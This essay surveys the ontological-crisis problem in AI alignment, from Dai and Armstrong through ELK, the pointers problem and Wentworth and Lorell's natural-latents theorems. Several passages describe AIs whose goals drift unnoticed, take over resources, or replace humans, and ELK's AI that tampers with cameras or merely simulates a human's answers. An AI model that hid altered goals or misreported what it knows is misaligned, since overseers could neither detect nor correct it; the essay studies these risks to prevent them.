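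Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends that when a person learns that something she values consists of something else, she should by default value the underlying thing in the same way. Someone who values warmth for its own sake should go on valuing it after learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles, even if she feels nothing when she pictures the particles. The page acknowledges that an agent that stopped caring about warmth altogether would be just as consistent, so its argument relies on what would seem sensible to a person who hasn't yet decided.

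The default doesn't settle what to do when a concept splits. *Ontology identification* discusses whether the diamond agent should count carbon-14, an isotope that forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier because it has two more neutrons. Chemists could add isotopes to their vocabulary without deciding which one mattered more, but the agent has to decide before it can count its diamonds. The article compares this to deciding how much people should care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental abilities that people value in one another.

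### Loss of faith and nihilism

Dai doubted that loss of faith in God, the usual human example of an ontological crisis, was a severe one. A world with gods, people and matter is much more like one with only people and matter than like a world of particles. He suggested treating the world without gods as the same ontology with the number of gods set to zero.

A commenter pointed out that a small change in ontology can still remove the whole basis of someone's values. If a person derives every duty from the principle that people ought to do what God wants, removing God from her ontology leaves her with no principles. Another person might rank outcomes by how much they displease God and use her other preferences only to break ties. Exact ties hardly ever occur when outcomes are uncertain, so those other preferences almost never affect what she does. If she removes God from her ontology, all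 her choices depend on them.

Dai questioned whether anyone really has such values, since religious people often break what they take to be God's commands. He thought their faith was one motive among many, and that they could fall back on the others. The first commenter also mentioned an easy way out: doing what God *would* want if he existed. Someone who did this would still use the concept of God without believing in him, whereas a historian of chemistry only retains the concept of phlogiston.

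*Which values are stable under ontology* goes further and argues that changes in ontology don't harm values. It holds that a believer who loses her faith must have valued something else all along, such as a sense of purpose or an accurate picture of the world, and can now pursue that directly. If she had valued faith for its own sake, she would have refused to change her mind. But this argument fits almost any outcome, because whatever she cares about afterwards, someone can say she had always cared about it. It also assumes that people choose whether to go on believing.

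Another commenter on Dai's post described being depressed for about two weeks after giving up the belief that the universe has meaning. The commenter recovered after coming to think that caring about things needs no justification beyond being built to care. This is only one person's account, but it seems to conflict with the idea that people keep their old concepts for valuing and never face a crisis, because the commenter's old source of motivation stopped working for a while.

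Dai thought there might be no principled way to translate human values into the terms of physics, and that people were therefore too quick to dismiss nihilism. One reply was that the problem is more likely to have too many solutions than none. The socket in the corridor is a small example, since "two steps from the left" and "one step from the right" are both reasonable translations of Old 3.

### Armstrong's types of crisis

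In October 2011, Stuart Armstrong considered on LessWrong what might happen if an AI's goals didn't survive a change of ontology. One of his examples is an AI that tries to maximise pleasure over time and then discovers relativity. Since time now depends on motion, it might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light, or forbid them to move. He distinguished five outcomes:

| What happens to the AI | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
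|---|---|---|
| It can no longer make sense of the world | Very unlikely | None |
| Its goals become completely scrambled, and it can't affect how well it meets them | Likelihood uncertain | Low |
| Its goals become completely scrambled, but it can still pursue them | People may notice the change | Very high |
| Its goals resemble the old ones with a lot of noise | People would find the change hard to detect | Maximal |
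| Its goals resemble the old ones with a little noise | Some precautions may still work | High |

A larger change isn't necessarily more dangerous. Armstrong thought that an AI with utterly alien goals might give itself away by its strange behaviour, while one with partly familiar goals could go unnoticed until it was too late. He considered the first case very unlikely because the AI would normally have discovered the new ontology from its own observations.

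Commenters disputed the table's two reassuring rows. One argued that an AI that cared only about moving a speck of dust on a distant, probably non-existent planet would still take over everything within reach, in case the planet existed. Armstrong answered a similar objection by saying he meant goals the AI can't influence at all. Another commenter doubted that an AI with broken goals would simply stop. A subsystem that manages its memory, for example, might keep pursuing its own targets with nothing left to restrain it. None of them had a working system to test, so the table is more useful as a list of possibilities than as a ranking of risks.

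In January 2016 Armstrong suggested that an ontological crisis might be the same problem as an AI behaving badly outside the environment in which it was trained. In both cases the AI has learned to rely on regularities that turn out to be missing, because it has moved somewhere new or because the world was never as it thought. This version of the problem can arise even if no programmer writes out an ontology by hand and defines a utility function over it. One of Armstrong's critics had already called that design unlikely in 2011. De Blanc had also warned that programmers may not understand an ontology that an agent has learned from experience, in which case they can't write the original *U* either.

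## From 2020: the dispute over whether advanced AI will keep human concepts

A neural network learns its own concepts from data, but people would state its goals using theirs. From about 2020, the argument was therefore increasingly about two ontologies that exist at the same time, and whether the machine's will still contain the human one as the machine becomes more capable. If it does, people can keep giving instructions in their own terms; otherwise, somebody has to translate those instructions into the machine's concepts.

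### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, described this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He observes that people want things to be good, not just to look good. He imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. Some of the worlds contain a genocide, but he notices only if the pictures include news reports of mass graves. An AI that learned from his rankings might conclude that he prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

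He also observes that people don't care directly about the complete physical state of the world. They had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields, and they care about other people, trees and cars rather than molecules. The things they care about are *latent variables*, unobserved quantities that a model uses to explain observations. For example, we infer that there is a tree from the light that reaches our eyes.

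It follows that human values take parts of human models as their input. In symbols, an idealised person chooses the action *a* that maximises

E[*U*(*X*) | do(*a*)],

where *X* stands for the variables in her model, do(*a*) means that she carries out the action, and E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by how probable her model makes them. An AI that predicts better than she does has probabilities for its own variables, *Y*, but *U* doesn't accept those as input. If the AI uses her model, it plans with worse predictions. If it uses its own, it needs a map from *Y* to *X*. De Blanc's φ was a map of this kind, but he could calculate it because he had both models written out in full.

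Some of the variables in *X* may not correspond to anything. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to actually be happy, and an AI with no ghosts in its model can't arrange that. Watching what she does won't always help the AI learn her values. For example, she may care about strangers whom her choices will never affect, in which case her choices don't reveal how much she cares.

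Some human concepts, such as "ghost", have no counterpart in the world, but many others probably do. Wentworth expects even an alien to recognise the pattern we call "tree", because you can learn about other trees by examining one. How serious the problem is depends on how many of the concepts people care about are like "ghost" rather than "tree".

Abram Demski, whose posts gave the problem its name, doubted that a general rule for matching concepts could solve it. He thought people have preferences about what to do when something they value turns out not to exist, and that an AI should learn those preferences too. He also gave a reason for the AI to respect a person's own model of the world. If the AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't trust that belief, she has reason to reject its plans even if it has her utility function exactly right.

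### When the best model has no diamond in it

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied a case in which an AI has information that people need and can't easily get. ARC described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A program called the predictor takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People approve plans whose predicted footage looks good, but such a plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict the footage correctly. So the developers train an extra part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

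The goal is for the reporter to be a *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's concepts into human ones. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator can look up where the diamond is. But training might instead produce a *human simulator*, which works out what a person who watched the footage would say. People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, and there both reporters give the same answers. If some of the people's answers are wrong, the simulator scores better.

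Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to improve the training answers, such as having the person who planned a trick label it, or having AI assistants teach people more science. For each method, they could imagine a predictor that relied on something people still didn't know. They then considered searching for the change to people's own model that would give the best predictions, and having people adopt it. They hoped this would be an ontology addition, in which people would come to understand transistors, for example, and keep their concepts of "diamond" and "robber" as they were.

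Their counterexample is an ontology shift. The model that predicts best may not use the familiar concepts, and someone who adopted it could describe the footage without being able to say whether the diamond was in the room. They didn't think this made the problem hopeless. They thought that if aliens who were simulating our universe gave us their code, we might recognise ourselves in it long before we could have discovered its rules, because the right correspondence between the code and our concepts might seem obvious once we found it. But they couldn't explain in general how people would know that a correspondence was right.

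The counterexample shows that such a shift is possible, which is enough for their method because they reject a training strategy if they can describe one coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely. They considered it unlikely that an AI would think in terms of vibrating strings while people thought in terms of particles. They also imagined an AI that predicts society from unfamiliar principles without referring to what individuals believe. They were most worried about "messy" mismatches, in which the AI's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of ours.

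Their evidence for messy mismatches was that researchers could recognise some structures inside large language models but could not recognise many others. This is weak evidence, because a network may store a familiar concept in an unfamiliar form.

*Core assumptions of ELK* points out that the problem presupposes some overlap between the predictor's ontology and the human's. If the predictor didn't in some sense know about the diamond, there might be no natural difference between translating its knowledge and simulating a person. The human concept must therefore be recoverable, even if the predictor doesn't retain it.

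Recovering human concepts from an advanced AI could still be difficult. Christiano and colleagues considered favouring the simplest reporter, the component that answers questions about what the AI knows. This would help if translating the AI's concepts into human ones were simple. However, a reporter that simulates a human's answers only has to be as complicated as the human's model of the world, while one that translates may need to get more complicated with each layer between the two ontologies, such as from solid bodies to molecules, atoms and fields.

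### People who go on caring

In 2022, the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that people were the best place to look for a solution. People who care about diamonds, dogs or their families usually go on caring as they learn more about what these things are. Turner and Pope think the explanation lies mostly in how people learn during their lifetimes, since the genome is unlikely to contain a description of each thing a person will come to value. If researchers understood this process, they might be able to build an AI that forms stable values in a similar way.

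Turner complained that research on idealised diamond-maximising agents had started from a very specific guess with little evidence behind it. He compared this to a friend suggesting that you look for your lost phone at one exact latitude and longitude. People, by contrast, are existing examples of minds that value real things.

Their argument convincingly shows that such minds are possible. It is harder to show that the human process would work in something much more capable, because people learn slowly and can't redesign their own brains. One critic thought that human values look stable only because of these limits, and that other parts of us would prove stable instead if we could modify ourselves freely. A defender replied that no bird can lift a ton, yet the principles of bird flight also apply to much more powerful aircraft. That is a good reason to study people, but it doesn't establish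 whether the principles of human valuing will scale as well as those of flight.

It is also unclear what counts as success. *Do we have any examples of humans successfully navigating an ontological crisis?* raises this problem for people who think morality requires a free will outside physics and then stop believing in one. They can respond in several ways, and it isn't obvious which is the successful one. Demski gave the example of someone who justifies nearly everything she values by saying that it makes her ancestors happy. If she stops believing that her ancestors are still around, she could

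- keep only the values that never depended on them;
- keep all her values and drop the justification;
- adopt a more abstract idea of what would make her ancestors happy;
- keep most of her values and revise the ones that the belief had distorted.

An observer could describe any of these as stable values. The critic of Turner and Pope made a similar point about contraception. People once valued sex and children more or less as a bundle, and may have decided which part was their "true" value only after contraception separated the two.

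Few people value diamonds for their chemical structure. A buyer may know that a diamond is a crystal of carbon and still refuse a stone grown in a laboratory, although it is the same kind of crystal. She has added the chemical concept to her everyday one but still uses the everyday one to choose, much as Dai had suggested people do in general. If this is typical, studying people can show how a mind keeps using its old concepts to value things, but reveals less about what happens when those concepts disappear. Turner and Pope's argument would then apply best to an AI that also learns mainly by adding concepts.

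### Concepts learned before goals

Developers usually train a language model first to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing (*pretraining*), and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks (*fine-tuning*). A commenter on an alignment forum argued that this order makes an ontological crisis less likely, because a pretrained model has already learned most of its concepts but has no real goals and isn't good at pursuing long plans. It therefore acquires goals after its ontology is largely in place, whereas de Blanc's agent already had its goal when its ontology changed.

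Another commenter agreed that this was promising but guessed that the concepts most closely related to the goals change most during fine-tuning, because training adjusts whatever affects the score and those concepts affect it most. Even if 99% of a model's concepts stay the same, the remaining 1% could be the ones its developers care about. The commenter had no measurements to support this guess, but it was a reason to look inside networks.

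Another premise of the argument is that the concepts a model learns in pretraining are human ones. There is a good case for this, since a model can't predict what people will write unless it captures much of what they mean, including when they write about things that don't exist. It learns about vampires and unicorns as well as trees, so it would at least have the concept of a ghost.

But the AI's concept may not be precise enough. One writer illustrates this with an eighteenth-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. You could explain at length why "soul" isn't quite what she cares about, or you could answer yes or no based on what you think her question is really about. The yes or no is more likely to help her, but only if you understand her concern well. An AI learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires, so its concept of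 what people care about might be good enough for predicting text but too vague to use as a goal. If developers later make the concept more precise, they have to check that it still refers to the same thing.

The argument also covers only some kinds of AI. *Foom & Doom 2* contrasts language models with a hypothetical "brain-like" AI. A language model almost always gives a particular output because a person would produce it in similar circumstances. The brain-like AI would give an output as part of a plan that results from its past and present rewards. Developers also use rewards to train language models, so a real system can fall between the two. The more rewards shape its behaviour, the less we can infer about how it plans from the fact that it learned its concepts from human writing.

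### Human concepts as tools for predicting people

A system could understand human concepts very well but use them only to predict people, much as a historian can understand phlogiston without ever using it to explain a fire. Unlike the historian, the system could do harm by limiting its use of the concepts in this way.

In 2024, people discussing Wentworth's work considered an extreme example, an AI that models everything as quantum fields. Wentworth asked why it would use human concepts if the fields gave better predictions. Someone answered that it could still work out what people would call a "company" and follow instructions about companies. Wentworth replied that the AI would pursue the goal as it understood it, which might not be the goal people had in mind.

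Another participant explained how the two could differ. If developers train the AI to match a philosopher's judgements, it might do this by modelling his beliefs, or by predicting how the air vibrates in the part of the room where he is speaking. Both methods give the same results throughout training. If he then leaves the room, the vibrations there no longer have anything to do with philosophy, but the AI could go on predicting them.

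A sceptic thought this was the ordinary problem of how an AI generalises beyond its training data and had little to do with alien concepts. The sceptic also argued that an AI trained to predict text would get a lot of practice at working out people's opinions, whatever concepts it used underneath. No computer could run the example's particle-level model, as its defender conceded, so a real AI would need concepts that summarise many particles at once, and "person" is a very useful one for predicting what people do. The example is better evidence that an AI could have a human concept without using it for its goal than that one will.

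In a discussion connected with *AI 68 Remarkably Reasonable Reactions*, someone asked whether an AI that started with alien concepts would move towards ours, since predicting people is so valuable. It would probably acquire our concepts. But if its goals were already defined in its own concepts, ours would be an ontology addition that helped it deal with us and left those goals unchanged.

### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

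Wentworth is more hopeful because of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the claim that many different kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same concepts because of how the world is structured. His example is a gas in a container. Molecules collide so chaotically that, after a short time, only a few quantities such as energy, volume and the number of particles still help anyone predict what the gas will do. This is a fact about the gas, so it should hold for an alien or an AI too. (Wentworth later worked on theorems about when such a concept must carry over to a new model.)

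In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he guessed that this hypothesis accounts for most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky had written that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". Wentworth described what he would expect if this were true:

1. Somebody builds AI agents that pursue goals and are far more capable than people.
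2. Human concepts have no accurate translation into the agents' concepts, or only one so long that developers can't reliably instil it.
3. Developers therefore can't give the agents human values, or even get them to follow instructions reliably, because the agents can't represent what the words mean.
4. An agent that wants to keep humans around uses its own concept of "human", and replaces us with something cheaper that fits it.

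In that world, Wentworth would find a 99% probability of doom reasonable. He put the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right about concepts at about 10–20%. The argument depends almost entirely on the second step, because if human concepts have short, accurate translations, instructions and human values are possible targets again.

Yudkowsky's reply was less sweeping than Wentworth's summary of his view. He said he wouldn't be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected larger differences in concepts related to action, and the largest in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, people call something "easy to understand" if understanding it takes them little effort. An AI that doesn't experience effort might instead classify problems by which of seven methods works on them. Yudkowsky regards both human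 values and *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, as heavily reflective.

This is more plausible than the claim that translation fails in general, and it concerns the concepts people most want an AI to share. One commenter replied that an AI has to predict people, whose behaviour depends on their values, so an efficient model of people should represent those values. Even values that people describe badly could be worth representing, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps a teacher predict students' mistakes. But this shows only that an AI would have a concept of human values as a fact about humans. The commenter agreed that the AI's own values needn't be related to that concept.

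Another commenter asked whether two people with different brains would have the same problem with each other. The usual answer is that two human brains are much more alike than a brain and a computer. The question is then how much difference is too much, and nobody in the discussion had a way to measure that.

Yudkowsky also guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably aim an AI at a goal its developers choose, even if the AI has a suitable concept. Wentworth doubted this guess, because he didn't expect standard training to reliably do that either. So both think an AI could keep a human concept and still not use it as its developers want.

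*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago website, predicts that everyday perceptual concepts will last, because once an AI can recognise dogs well, there may be no better way to do it than by the features people use. It predicts that theoretical concepts will change a lot, since modern physics differs far more from ancient Greek physics than our idea of a dog differs from the Greeks'. It also predicts that an AI will invent concepts for its own purposes, as the inventors of chess invented the pawn.

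This division is helpful, but it leaves open where reflective concepts belong. Under it, new theoretical concepts are a danger mainly because they would make an AI harder for people to interpret. New physics needn't remove "dog" or "person" from the AI's ontology, any more than it removed them from ours.

The essay also asks whether developers could "lock" an AI's ontology so that it would never, for example, stop believing in human beings. Locking all of it might prevent the AI from learning, because some new beliefs require new concepts. Locking only part would be similar to how ontology engineers protect a core vocabulary while the rest changes. But engineers can read the vocabulary they protect, whereas developers would first have to find the relevant concepts inside a network.

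### Networks that resemble one another

Some researchers looked for evidence about shared concepts by comparing neural networks. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues suggested that similar features form in different networks, because several vision networks had all learned to detect edges and curves. They called their evidence anecdotal. In 2024, Huh and colleagues went further with the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. They claimed that networks were representing the world in increasingly similar ways, even when they were trained on different data or when one was trained on images and another on text. They thought the networks were all approaching a model of the reality behind the data.

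Critics have since offered a less ambitious explanation, that networks trained on photographs and networks trained on text learn similar concepts because people photograph and write about the same things, the ones they care about. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would give a broader sample, but people also designed the instruments that produce these data and decided what to measure. To test the two explanations, researchers would need networks trained on data with much less human selection, such as simulations of quantum systems.

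The vision results are also less impressive than they sound. An edge detector is close to the mathematically best way to encode small parts of an image, so we should expect different networks to find it, but we have much less reason to expect them to agree on "dog". Researchers may also notice tidy features that recur and pay less attention to untidy ones, such as a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

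A deeper objection is that there may be no single best model of the world for networks to approach. Physicists use different theories at different scales, and these don't always fit together smoothly. For instance, ray optics predicts infinite brightness along the bright curve that sunlight makes inside a cup, and physicists need extra concepts to describe what happens there. If no single model is best, a very capable AI might keep many ontologies for different purposes. That would count against the Platonic hypothesis but in favour of ontology additions.

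Neither objection gives much reason to doubt that networks trained on human data learn many human concepts. But both imply that this depends on the training data, which developers could change.

Even if Huh and colleagues are right, similarity between networks doesn't show that any one network keeps its concepts. Suppose every chemist in 1750 explained fire by phlogiston and every chemist in 1850 explained it by oxygen. Chemists would agree with each other about fire at both dates, even though chemistry had dropped a central concept in between. Similarly, two large networks might resemble each other more than two small ones do, while sharing few concepts with the small ones. If all networks approach one best model of reality, any human concept that isn't in that model may disappear from all of them.

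A network could also keep every concept it learned and still not resemble any other network. A similarity score summarises many inputs, so it can stay high while a few concepts change, including the ones a goal depends on. To find out whether a network keeps a concept, researchers have to compare the network with earlier versions of itself.

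## 2025: when an old concept can be recovered from a new model

A model that predicts how the two ends of a gas tank resemble each other contains enough information to work out the gas's temperature, even if it has no separate variable for temperature. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved a general version of this, showing exactly which concepts in one model must be computable from any other model that makes the same predictions. They stated the result for two agents, but it also applies to one agent before and after learning.

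### Two models with the same predictions

Wentworth and Lorell's two agents, Alice and Bob, give the same probability to every combination of observations but may explain the observations with different latent variables. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine had argued that theories can make the same predictions and still have completely different internal structures. Agreement about predictions is therefore not enough for Alice to translate Bob's concepts into hers, and Wentworth and Lorell asked what else she needs.

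In a sealed tank of gas that has settled to an even temperature, *X*₁ could be the position and velocity of every molecule in a small region at the left end, and *X*₂ the same for a region at the right end. Alice and Bob must agree on the joint probabilities of *X*₁ and *X*₂, but they can disagree about everything else, including what would happen if someone lit a match.

A latent variable *M* *mediates* between the two observations if they are independent once *M* has a fixed value:

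P(*x*₁, *x*₂ | *M*) = P(*x*₁ | *M*) P(*x*₂ | *M*).

Temperature is an example. If you don't know the temperature of a gas, finding fast molecules at the left end makes fast molecules at the right end more likely, because both are signs that the gas is hot. If you do know the temperature, you can learn practically nothing more about the right end from the left, because chaotic collisions have destroyed any other connection between them.

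A variable *R* is *redundant* if either observation is enough to work it out, so that

*R* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

with probability 1. Temperature comes close to this as well, since each region contains so many molecules that both give almost the same estimate.

A *natural latent* both mediates and is redundant. Most variables fail at least one of these conditions. The velocity of a single molecule at the left end isn't redundant, because nobody can work it out from the right end. "Hotter than 20 °C" is nearly always redundant but doesn't mediate, because someone who knows only this can still learn from the left end how hot the right end is likely to be.

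### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

The main theorem is that if *M* mediates between the observations and *R* is redundant, then *R* is a function of *M*. To prove this for two observations, let *p* be the probability that *R* has a particular value *r* when *M* is fixed. Since *R* equals both *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂), *p* is also the probability that both functions give *r*. But *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once *M* is fixed, so that probability is *p* × *p*. Since *p* equals its own square, it must be 0 or 1. *R* therefore has only one possible value for each value of *M*.

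Real variables meet these conditions only approximately, so the theorem needs a version with errors. The *conditional entropy* H(*R* | *M*) is the average uncertainty about *R*, in bits, that remains for someone who knows *M*. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a compact proof that, in the case of two observations, amounts to

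H(*R* | *M*) ≤ I(*X*₁; *X*₂ | *M*) + H(*R* | *X*₁) + H(*R* | *X*₂).

The first term on the right is the information the observations still give about each other when *M* is fixed, which is zero for a perfect mediator. The other two terms measure how far *R* is from being redundant. If all three are small, *M* nearly determines *R*.

This inequality assumes a joint probability distribution for *R* and *M*, although they come from different agents' models. For readers who may find this suspect, the same post includes a version without that assumption, based on the lengths of computer programs. The exact theorem doesn't have this problem, because *R* is then a function of the observations, which both models contain.

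### Why only natural latents have a guarantee

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent mediates by assumption. It then follows from the theorem that her latent is a function of his. She doesn't need to know anything else about his model, which could be one that nobody has thought of yet.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that if Alice's latent is a function of Bob's whichever mediator he uses, hers must be natural. Bob could use *X*₁ itself, because once *X*₁ is fixed there is nothing more to learn from it about *X*₂. He would then explain the right end of the tank directly by the left end, with no notion of temperature. Alice's latent would be a function of his only if it were a function of *X*₁. But Bob could also use *X*₂, so her latent must be a function of *X*₂ too, which makes it redundant. The theorem assumes that both agents' latents mediate,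 so hers is natural. Without that assumption, a constant would also meet the requirement, because it is a function of everything.

Using a whole observation as a latent is an odd way to model the world, and few agents would learn to do it. A concept that isn't natural may still be computable from every model that agents actually adopt, but this theorem can't guarantee it.

If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each is a function of the other, and they differ only as Celsius differs from Fahrenheit.

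### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the version with errors by a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes the median, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. With heads as 1 and tails as 0, the median is just whichever side came up more often. (The script in the online version of *Natural Latents* counts a tie as heads.)

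Here *M* is the bias and *R* is the median of the first batch. Flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median, so H(*R* | *X*₁) is also zero. The remaining term is H(*R* | *X*₂), the uncertainty about the first batch's median given only the second batch.

Every number of heads in the second batch, *N*₂, from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely. Given *N*₂, the probability of *N*₁ heads in the first batch is

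[1001! / (*N*₂! (1000 − *N*₂)!)] × [1000! / (*N*₁! (1000 − *N*₁)!)] × [(*N*₁ + *N*₂)! (2000 − *N*₁ − *N*₂)! / 2001!].

Adding this up over all *N*₁ from 500 to 1,000 gives the probability *q* that the first median is heads, and the uncertainty is −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*). If the second batch had 500 heads, the uncertainty is about 1 bit. With 520 heads, *q* is about 0.82 and the uncertainty is about 0.68 bits. With 600 heads, there is almost none. The average over all values of *N*₂ is 0.058 bits.

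Wentworth and Lorell check this with a rough estimate. A batch of 1,000 flips gives the bias to within about 0.03, so the medians are likely to differ only if the bias is that close to one half. This happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then close to 1 bit, so the average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits.

Their general bound counts the redundancy error twice, so someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median. They leave tightening the bound to 0.058 bits as an exercise. That tighter bound follows from the inequality above because one of the two redundancy errors is zero. Calculated directly, the uncertainty is about 0.041 bits. It would be a full bit without any information about the coin, so the bias nearly determines the median.

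Neither variable in this example is fully natural. The median doesn't mediate, because even if we know the flips are mostly heads, seeing 900 heads in the first batch makes about 900 likely in the second. The bias mediates perfectly, but no finite batch determines it exactly. Rounding the bias would make it easier to recover from either batch, but each batch would then contain some information about the other that the rounded bias doesn't capture.

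### One agent before and after learning

The theorem applies to a single learner if we treat her old model as Alice's and her new one as Bob's. If an old concept was natural over two parts of the world, and the new model predicts those parts equally well and explains how they are related, she can compute the old concept from the new model. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check whether a concept is likely to survive theories that don't exist yet. De Blanc's method could search for a translation between any two finite models, but this theorem gives conditions under which a concept must have an accurate translation.

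Recovering a concept in this sense means recovering its values. A caloric theorist might have explained the even warmth of the tank by the density of caloric in it. If that density rises steadily with temperature, density and temperature are the same natural latent under different names, and a molecular theory that explains why both ends are equally warm must determine both quantities. A physicist can then compute the caloric density, which is the kind of partial recovery that Ladyman and Lorenzetti had in mind.

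The theorem leaves open whether the new model keeps the old concept as a variable. A new model may track the energies of billions of molecules without a variable for their average, so temperature can be recovered from the model even though the model doesn't represent it. The theorem also leaves open whether an agent will use the recovered concept. An agent whose goal is to keep a room at 20 °C could compute the temperature from its new model, but its designers would still have to connect the goal to that computation.

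Many concepts people care about are hard to infer from ordinary observations. In the diamond-in-the-vault example, a good enough fake produces the same camera footage as the real stone. Whether the diamond is still there is therefore not a function of the footage, and the theorem can't guarantee a translation in the cases where people most need one. A chemical test might distinguish the fake from the real stone, but someone would have to include its result among the observations.

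### A concept that can be lost

A village has two wells, and the water in each is clear or cloudy. The villagers believe in a spirit who is in a good mood on half of all days. Each well matches the spirit's mood, clear for good and cloudy for bad, on about 94.7% of days. Whether one well matches is independent of whether the other does, so the wells agree 90% of the time. The mood is a mediator because someone who knew it would learn nothing more about one well from the other.

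A geologist then finds that water flows from the upper well to the lower one. In her model, the upper well is cloudy on half of all days and the lower well matches it nine times out of ten. She and the villagers make exactly the same predictions about the wells. Her mediator is the state of the upper well, which does not fully determine the mood. Someone who knows only that the upper well is clear still has 0.30 bits of uncertainty about the mood. Looking at both wells helps on most days, but when they disagree, the mood is equally likely to have been good or bad.

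So the spirit's mood fails the redundancy condition, and a villager who adopts the geologist's model may lose the concept. She might remember the old rule and work out how confident her neighbours would be that the spirit was pleased. Christiano and colleagues would call this simulating the villagers, not translating what she knows about the wells.

### What noise does to the guarantee

The numbers in this example come from a standard problem in information theory. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) relates natural latents to two older measures of what two observations share. In 1973, Péter Gács and János Körner measured the largest redundant variable, which *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes as the finest grouping of the observations that each side can determine on its own. In 1975, Aaron Wyner measured the simplest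 mediator. The *mutual information*, how much one observation reduces uncertainty about the other, lies between these two figures or equals them. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

| Observations | Largest redundant variable | Mutual information | Simplest mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of a random bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The same, but a fresh random bit replaces one copy 1% of the time | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
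| The two wells | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |

One per cent of noise reduces the largest redundant variable to a constant, because every combination of observations is then possible. If a 0 on the left can occur with either a 0 or a 1 on the right, *f*₂ must have the same value for both, and by the same argument *f*₁ must have the same value for a 0 and a 1 on the left. The same is true of two noisy measurements of one quantity, as *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* (2026) shows for normally distributed errors.

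In a noisy world, then, only the approximate theorem is very useful, and it matters how small the errors can be. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates this for a pair of normally distributed measurements. It defines the redundancy error as how much the other measurement would still reveal about the latent once the first is known. If the latent has to mediate perfectly, this error approaches half a bit on each side as the correlation approaches 1, but drops to zero when the measurements are identical. If some mediation error is acceptable, the best balance between the two errors approaches about 0.21 bits of each.

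How much these errors matter depends on how much information the concept carries. An error of half a bit is minor for a temperature that two good thermometers determine to within one part in a thousand, which is about ten bits. It would be large for a yes-or-no concept such as the spirit's mood, which carries at most one bit.

These calculations also allow the latent to include some randomness, whereas the 2025 theorem requires something close to a definite function of each observation. An earlier version of the argument, in *Minimal motivation of natural latents*, guaranteed only that Alice could compute probabilities for her latent from Bob's. It is still unknown whether a latent without randomness can always do nearly as well as one with it. Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for an answer. By July 2026, the person who did these calculations claimed to have settled only the case of normal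 distributions.

### When the predictions change as well

The theorem assumes that the old and new models agree about the relevant observations. This is a strong assumption, because people usually adopt a new theory for its different predictions, as Kuhn pointed out. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that nearly equal predictions don't guarantee nearly equal latents, at least when closeness between predictions is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

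The counterexample is a channel that carries a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the output matches the input, and another is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. The message is a natural latent for the first agent, to within a billionth of a bit, while the second agent's natural latent is empty because it treats the input and output as unrelated. The latents differ by a million bits, though the divergence between the agents' predictions is only about 50 bits.

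Fifty bits is small only compared with a million, since the agents expect very different things. But the example is a good model of a sudden ontology shift. If the trusting agent sees a single garbled output, she switches to the other view and loses her concept of the message that appears at both ends. One commenter doubted that a theory of concepts should rule out such shifts, because a short paper with a clever experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain.

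A learner can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing observations on which the theories agree. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict almost the same results for two weighings of a slow cart. The cart's mass is close to natural over these weighings, because either weighing reveals the mass and the mass explains why the results match. Any relativistic model that explains the match should therefore come close to determining the same figure. But the theorem doesn't show whether that figure is the rest mass or the relativistic mass, which differ noticeably only in fast-moving bodies.

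### Organising many concepts at once

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem compares one latent with another, while Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) compares whole systems of concepts. Roughly, as *Elementary condensation* puts it, any two agents who divide up the same data well enough will agree on which concepts it contains.

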